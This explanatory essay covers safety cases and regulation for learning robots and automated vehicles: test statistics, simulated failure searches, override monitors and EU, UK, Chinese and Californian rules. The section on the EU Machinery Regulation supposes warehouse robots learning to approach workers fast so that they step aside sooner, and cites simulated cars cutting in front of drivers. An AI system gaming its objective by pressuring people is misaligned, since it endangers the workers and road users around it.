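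The researchers suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit, programming the robots to avoid it, and repeating the tests.

### What a clean record can prove

Even if the robots had stayed out of the zone in every run, the tests would have proved little. Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

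(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This approximation is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the robots might still enter the zone in up to 0.3 percent of runs. The approximation is too rough for only five clean runs, where the exact equation gives an upper limit of 45 percent.

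The numbers are much larger for road deaths. The US rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 and has fallen a little since. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars kill people no more often than that, a company would need

3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

without a death. At a rate of 1.1, it would need about 273 million. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take more than 11 years to cover 250 million miles. Waymo's whole fleet would have needed almost two and a half years at the two million miles a week it was driving in autumn 2025.

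A fleet exactly as safe as the average would also be very likely to fail this test, because it would have three deaths on average over that distance. Even a fleet three times as safe would have a 63 percent chance of at least one death. After one death, the company would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same claim.

### When the miles are not independent

The rule of three treats every mile as a separate trial of the same system, but a software update changes the system. Miles driven with the old version still count if the update did not affect the behaviour in question, which is hard to establish. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, followed a change to how its cars predicted other road users. If a company updates its software every six weeks and drives two million miles a week, each version covers 12 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit on the death rate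 for that version alone is 25 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the US rate.

Failures that affect many machines at once are a separate problem. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis drive 250 million miles in 300 days without stalling together. If a mass stop is triggered by a city-wide event, such as San Francisco's blackout, the 300 days count as at most 300 trials, however many miles the cars drove. The upper limit on the rate of mass stops is then 3 ÷ 300 per day, or nearly four a year.

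The cloakroom requirements have a similar weakness. They allow for faults in 10 percent of the swarm, which is two robots in a swarm of 20. If each robot independently has a 1 percent chance of losing communication during an event, the chance that three or more lose it is only about 0.1 percent. But radio interference from thousands of phones could cut off all 20 robots together, and the requirements don't cover that.

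### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can learn more from each test by testing situations in which the machine is likely to fail. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) show this with AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. They tested the trained policy from random starting positions, and then from positions 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

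| | Required | 500 random runs | 250 runs starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three thresholds in the random runs but only one when it started near the obstacle. If one mission in 50 started there, the overall success rate would fall only from 60.8 to 60.7 percent, so random testing would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

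The drop in the success rate could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about six points for the runs near the obstacle and four for the random ones. The random runs therefore do not establish a 60 percent success rate either. The increase in time spent in unsafe zones is larger, but even the average of 15.5 steps, which is under the limit of 20, is weak evidence, because the limit applies to each mission and many missions could exceed it.

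Search software can repeatedly change the starting positions to bring the vehicle closer to failure. It finds failures efficiently but does not show how often they would happen in use. Even if it finds none, the vehicle may still fail in conditions the simulator leaves out, such as a wet floor.

Model checking addresses part of this by examining every possible run of a simplified mathematical model. Its result depends on engineers writing the requirement correctly. In the formulas Imrie and colleagues published, the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal are swapped, so as written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 percent of missions. Their results suggest that this is only a write-up error, but a model checker given the wrong formula would test it as written.

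Others are working on safety cases for learned controllers for drones. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called SAFE-RL and demonstrates it on three applications for small drones.

### A simple monitor with the power to override

If engineers cannot verify a complex controller, they can add a much simpler program that checks its commands and replaces dangerous ones. They then have to prove only that the simple program keeps the machine safe, whatever the complex one commands. Imrie and colleagues suggest this approach for their vehicle if its failures can be traced to particular actions.

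In the cloakroom, a monitor could keep each robot out of the exit zone. The robots can travel at 2 metres per second, and the buffer is half a metre wide. To stop within it, a robot at full speed would have to brake at

2² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 4 metres per second squared

AERoS requires the robots' acceleration to stay below that value. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, the robot has 30 centimetres left in which to stop and must brake at 6.7 metres per second squared. The monitor would therefore have to act before the robot reached the buffer, or limit the robot's speed near it. At half a metre per second, with the same delay, braking at about 0.3 metres per second squared is enough.

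The proof also assumes that the monitor has the robot's correct position, so the monitor needs a source of position data separate from the main controller's, such as a beacon at the exit.

Even perfect monitors on individual robots do not guarantee a safe swarm. If each monitor stops its robot at the edge of the zone, several robots may collect there and block the way to the exit. Stopping would also break the rule on idle robots, because one stationary robot out of five is already 20 percent of the swarm. A better monitor would turn the robot back, but the engineers would have to test what happens when several robots turn back at once.

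### Evidence from real events

Operators can strengthen a safety case, or find out that it is wrong, by recording what happens in service. To find problems before someone is injured, they could count more frequent warning signs, such as robots entering the buffer, close approaches to guests and calls for help. They could start with events for 50 people and move to larger events only if the counts stay within the limits in the safety case.

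Each expansion of the swarm for a larger event needs its own evidence, because crowding may produce behaviour that never appeared in the smaller swarm. Five robots form 10 possible pairs, while 100 form 4,950.

A mathematical model can also help while the swarm is running. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, 180 people operated a simulated swarm of delivery drones. A model estimated how long the mission would take with the current number of drones, and the operators decided whether to pay for more. The estimates improved the team's performance without significantly increasing the operators' workload. The model predicted delivery times rather than danger, but operators could use a similar forecast to remove robots before a cloakroom became too crowded.

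### Arguing towards a conclusion already chosen

A safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe, so the people preparing it may look for evidence that confirms the claim. An official review in 2009 found this problem in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. NCC Group, a security consultancy, similarly argues that loosely defined safety goals let companies cherry-pick data and claim to have met them.

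Repeated testing can have the same effect without any dishonesty. Suppose an unsafe controller has a 5 percent chance of passing a set of tests. If engineers try 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

AMLAS and AERoS both encourage engineers to revise a design that fails. That is sensible, but the engineers need new tests for each attempt and a record of the failed attempts.

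The main defence is to make the claim precise enough to be proved wrong and to have someone else try to refute it. In AMLAS-RL, a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see while they build the system. A safety argument also need not end in approval. For the fire-exit requirement, the researchers published the evidence against their own swarm. But they had no product to sell, and a company with a launch date might be tempted to redraw the zone. York's guidance offers limited protection against this because, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledge, it is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

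### Simulated people who never learn

The 2024 tests had robots, carriers and walls, but no guests. Engineers could add simulated people who walk to the counter and wait. But real guests might learn to exploit the robots' caution, as pedestrians may with automated cars, or crowd round the robots, as diners did at Caltech.

*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) argues that wrong assumptions about how people interact with automation often cause systems to break down, and that the safety case needs checking throughout a system's life. Developers do not always study the setting beforehand. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects in York's own programme and found that only one, on AI for ambulance calls, had used a method to study the wider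 human work setting.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object that attention has shifted from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe. In the cloakroom, a barrier between guests and robots might improve safety more than a better model of how guests walk.

Defenders of simulation can reply that it doesn't need to predict what people will do. Engineers can simulate people who crowd the robots, block them or ignore them, and find out which habits the swarm can handle safely. The safety case can then state those limits, and staff can check whether guests stay within them. If the limit is nine close approaches in 1,000 seconds and staff count 15, the safety case no longer covers that event, even if nobody has been hurt. This works only for habits that engineers thought to simulate and staff know to count, so the first events still need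 people on hand who can shut the swarm down.

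## Laws for machines whose behaviour was not fully specified

The researchers who tested the cloakroom swarm chose their own safety claims, but a company that sells robots has to meet requirements that legislators wrote, often before the robot existed. Learning machines make those requirements harder to write because legislators want the maker to deal with hazards before anyone gets hurt, and the maker cannot list everything the machine will do.

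The European Union regulates machines whose behaviour was not fully specified through its ordinary product law. Its Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers most powered equipment with moving parts, including warehouse robots, but not robotaxis, because cars have separate approval rules.

The EU Machinery Regulation may cover delivery robots only in part. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a road vehicle with no specific EU law counts as machinery, except for risks that come from travelling on public roads. If a pavement is part of the road, the Regulation would cover the risk of a robot's lid trapping fingers, but perhaps not the risk of the robot blocking a kerb ramp.

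Exhibitors can also show machines that do not comply, as long as a sign makes this clear and they protect people during demonstrations. The recitals justify this exemption on the grounds that such displays "would not present any safety risk", but humanoids have kicked children at shows in China.

### What the maker has to foresee

Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before selling it. For machines that learn, the assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of their behaviour.

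Suppose robots learn from experience to shorten their trips by approaching workers fast, which makes the workers step aside sooner. The maker intended the shorter trips and could have foreseen the faster approach, since researchers have already seen simulated cars cut in front of drivers for the same reason. If the robots' new routes led them to gather in front of a fire exit at the end of each shift, the maker could argue that it neither intended nor foresaw this. That argument might still fail, because a separate, stricter rule says that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

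The assessment must also cover interactions between machines that are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". Forty robots sold with one fleet management program fit that description. Robots from two makers sharing an aisle probably do not, although Burton and colleagues expect the least predictable behaviour in mixed fleets. The cloakroom swarm is a borderline case because it has no central controller.

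### A learning robot in a warehouse

Suppose a company wants to sell a wheeled robot that carries boxes through aisles where people walk. The company trained the route-planning policy in simulation, and the robot keeps learning from its trips after delivery to the customer. A separate neural network detects people in the camera images and slows the robot down.

The company starts by defining what the robot is for and what misuse could result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a tired worker riding on the robot. The company must then remove each hazard by design if it can, add protection against those that remain, and warn users about any remaining risk.

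The robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space, or change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, it could learn a new route but not raise its speed limit near people. It must also work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

Where relevant, the robot must respond to people appropriately, for example with speech or movement, and communicate what it is about to do. But it only has to communicate this to "operators", the people who install, run, maintain, clean or move the machine. A worker from another department who meets the robot in an aisle is not an operator, and is more likely to be confused by it, as passengers were by the cleaning robots at the airport.

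The rules on remote supervision may be the hardest to satisfy. A supervisor must be able to receive alerts and to stop the robot, start it or send it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive. If a lost connection counts as inactive, a network failure would stop all forty robots at once, wherever they were. But under another rule, a failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The company could program the robots to clear the fire exits before stopping, but they would arguably be operating without supervision while they did so.

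The robot also has to record data on its safety-related decisions and log the versions of its safety software. The company keeps the decision data for a year and the log for five. It compiles a technical file that describes the system's capabilities, limitations, data and testing, then signs a declaration that the robot complies, and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. It keeps the technical file for at least ten years.

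If the maker later has reason to believe that the robot does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and tell the authorities if there is a risk to people. A customer, such as a warehouse, takes on the maker's duties if it retrains the robot in a way the maker had not planned, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and significant new protective measures are needed to deal with that hazard or risk.

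### When an outside body must check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but they need an independent assessor, called a notified body, when a safety component or embedded system uses machine learning to keep people safe and its behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The notified body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or inspect each unit.

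The need for a compulsory outside check depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. In the example, the network that detects people does, so if it counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. The company could instead use a laser scanner with fixed rules to stop the robot and leave only route planning to the learned policy. It could then avoid the outside check if the scanner met suitable harmonised standards, which are European standards that count as evidence of compliance.

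Because the outside check covers only learned safety systems, makers have a reason to keep safety functions simple, which is good engineering. But if forty robots each stop correctly for people and together block an exit, the notified body may never have examined the policy that brought them there.

An outside check also cannot turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose the network misses nobody in 3,000 independent test encounters. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as

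3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

If 40 robots each meet 50 people a day, they have 2,000 encounters and possibly two misses a day. A good assessor would notice this and ask for more tests or a second sensor.

### Whether a fixed policy is "self-evolving"

Many companies stop a policy from learning before they sell the robot. The policy can still produce behaviour they did not expect, because the robot may meet a situation unlike any in its training. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the outside check applies to a policy that no longer learns.

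In an article republished by Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of Intertek argues that the term covers policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. He interprets it as referring to what a system can do as a result of learning, whenever the learning took place. Intertek is a testing and certification company, so it would benefit from this interpretation.

The wording suggests that a frozen policy, which stays the same after sale, is not "self-evolving". The term normally describes something that goes on changing, and the rule about an intended evolution after sale would make little sense for a policy that doesn't change. The recitals on EUR-Lex also exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen policy cannot learn, but it is debatable whether it is "programmed only" to execute certain functions,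 since its behaviour came from training.

The reasons given for the outside check support Balaire. The recitals mention opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a frozen network can have all of these. A narrow definition would miss a major source of unexpected behaviour, which is new situations rather than changes to the policy. But freezing a policy keeps the version the company tested in service, and a narrow definition would reward companies for doing this.

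The narrow reading is closer to the law's wording, though the broad one fits its purpose better. Until a court or official guidance settles which is correct, a company whose frozen network performs a safety function would be prudent to go to a notified body. The general duties to assess risks and prevent hazards apply on either reading.

### The change made in 2026

A learned safety system in a machine would also have had to meet the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU changed this with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation, so that makers do not have to assess the same component twice.

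The amending text on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to write those requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. It leaves the January 2027 date for the rest of the Machinery Regulation unchanged. In the meantime, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their systems comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that the machinery change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

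Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a "two-year limbo". In its example, a forklift's AI braking fails to detect the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

The criticism is partly overstated. The same law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other products until August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had not been moved. The Machinery Regulation already requires a record of safety decisions, but only to show authorities that the machine complies, and the regulation gives the forklift driver no right to see it.

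The delay matters most for behaviour that appears only in use. The AI Act requirements that the Commission must carry over include monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Machinery Regulation's duties of this kind are less extensive, and it only requires makers to test samples of machines already sold when the risks make this appropriate. From January 2027 until the new requirements arrive, the EU will therefore have detailed rules on predicting a machine's behaviour but weaker rules on finding out how it behaves after sale.

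### Britain, China and California

Three other sets of rules cover automated vehicles on the road. They differ in when they take effect and how much they require a company to predict.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | When they act | What the company has to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Mostly before sale | Hazards foreseeable at sale, including those from intended learning |
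| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | Before and during use, and after an incident | Anything that would make the car less safe than a careful and competent driver |
| China's safety standard | Draft for approval finished in June 2026 | In the design of the car | Lost communications and failed remote assistance |
| California's rules | Adopted in April 2026 and in use | Mainly during operation | Little in advance, but it must correct what officials find |

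In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorisation to identify the features that allow a vehicle to drive itself. The company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation is called the authorised self-driving entity. It takes general responsibility for the vehicle afterwards, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. Companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board need a separate licence, so regulators could pursue the operator if a fleet stalled because too few people were answering its requests for help, even if another company had built the cars.

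The government has to publish safety principles for judging the vehicles. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official explanatory notes, describes their aim as a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard doesn't depend on whether the company could have predicted a particular failure. The Cruise car would have failed it by driving on with the woman underneath. The standard applies less clearly to a fleet that has few crashes overall but keeps entering closed lanes. Officials would approve the fleet if they compared total injuries, but not if they asked what a careful driver does at a line of cones.

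Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. The Act also includes a procedure for when the responsible company no longer exists. This is a realistic precaution, since Uber sold its self-driving division and General Motors shut down Cruise.

The Act also creates independent inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame. This suits harm that no single party caused, because inspectors can examine the software, the road layout and the regulator together. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers pay claims from other road users. If a regulated company has broken a requirement, the government can also order redress, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance", which could cover people stuck behind a stalled fleet. Someone who crashes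 a dozen vehicles behind a car that amplified a traffic wave would find it harder to get compensation, because they would have to trace the crash to that car.

Much of this is not yet in operation. Carrilho, writing in September 2026, expected full implementation through secondary legislation, with 2027 as the target.

China's approach is narrower. After the mass stop in Wuhan, officials completed the draft of a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems on 16 June 2026. According to 凤凰网, the draft requires a car to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote staff. The maker has to foresee one kind of failure instead of every possible one, and engineers can test the car's response by disconnecting it.

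How much the standard would help depends on what counts as coping when a car loses contact. A car that stops in a fast lane has responded without outside help. If cars are tested one at a time and can pass by stopping, a hundred compliant cars can still block an expressway. The standard would work better against mass stops if the tests included many cars losing contact at once and gave credit for leaving the lane.

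California's rules of April 2026 rely more on watching how the cars behave. They allow the Department of Motor Vehicles to restrict part of a company's service, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city rides continue. Officials did not have to prove who was at fault or explain the software before acting. A restriction can also address a problem that only a fleet can cause, such as too many cars in one district.

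The rules also let police issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These suit a single illegal turn better than a defect shared by many cars. If seven cars enter the same road closure, police may issue seven notices for one software fault. The notices may be most useful for counting how often a behaviour occurs, which crash statistics do not show. They are less useful when every car obeys the law and the harm comes from the cars' combined effect.

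### Whether a duty to foresee the unforeseen is possible to meet

Makers can object that an open-ended duty is impossible to meet. Burton and McDermid support the factual part of this objection. Some triggering conditions remain unknown after testing, and they consider those involving combinations of surroundings and system states difficult or impossible to predict. A company could therefore test conscientiously and still break a rule that its control system must never create a hazard. The duty would also be a heavy burden for small firms, which make up about 98 percent of the machinery sector according to EUR-Lex.

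The Machinery Regulation partly addresses machines whose behaviour was not fully specified. If current technology does not allow a maker to meet a safety objective, the maker must get as close as possible. The risk assessment covers foreseeable hazards and includes misuse only if people's behaviour was predictable. But limiting the duty to what is foreseeable can reward a company for not looking very hard for hazards.

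The usual reply is that manufacturers are best placed to find out how their machines will behave. The recitals use this argument to leave the assessment to the manufacturer, who has detailed knowledge of the design and production. It is at least as good an argument for requiring the manufacturer to search for emergent behaviour. Unlike a worker in the aisle, the warehouse robot's manufacturer has the policy, the training data and the simulator, and may receive records from every customer.

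However, the maker may not know, for example, that a customer stacks boxes beside a blind corner, or that temporary staff who have never encountered a robot arrive in December. The maker also has an interest in finding that the robot is safe. A workable duty would therefore require makers to search for hazards before and after sale, using methods that others can inspect, and require customers to report what they see.

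Legislators can also separate punishment from compensation. It would be unfair to prosecute a company for a hazard that no reasonable search would have found. But an insurer can compensate an injured pedestrian without anyone proving that the company should have foreseen the crash, and the fleet's premiums then reflect the harm it does. The objection that emergent behaviour is impossible to foresee has little force against this arrangement, because insuring against accidents doesn't require predicting any particular one.

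Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for cases where something relevant is missing and neither the system nor the people checking it have detected the gap. They conclude that the remedy has to come from outside. Outsiders brought Waymo's school-bus violations to public attention, although it took the company's own engineers to find the cause.
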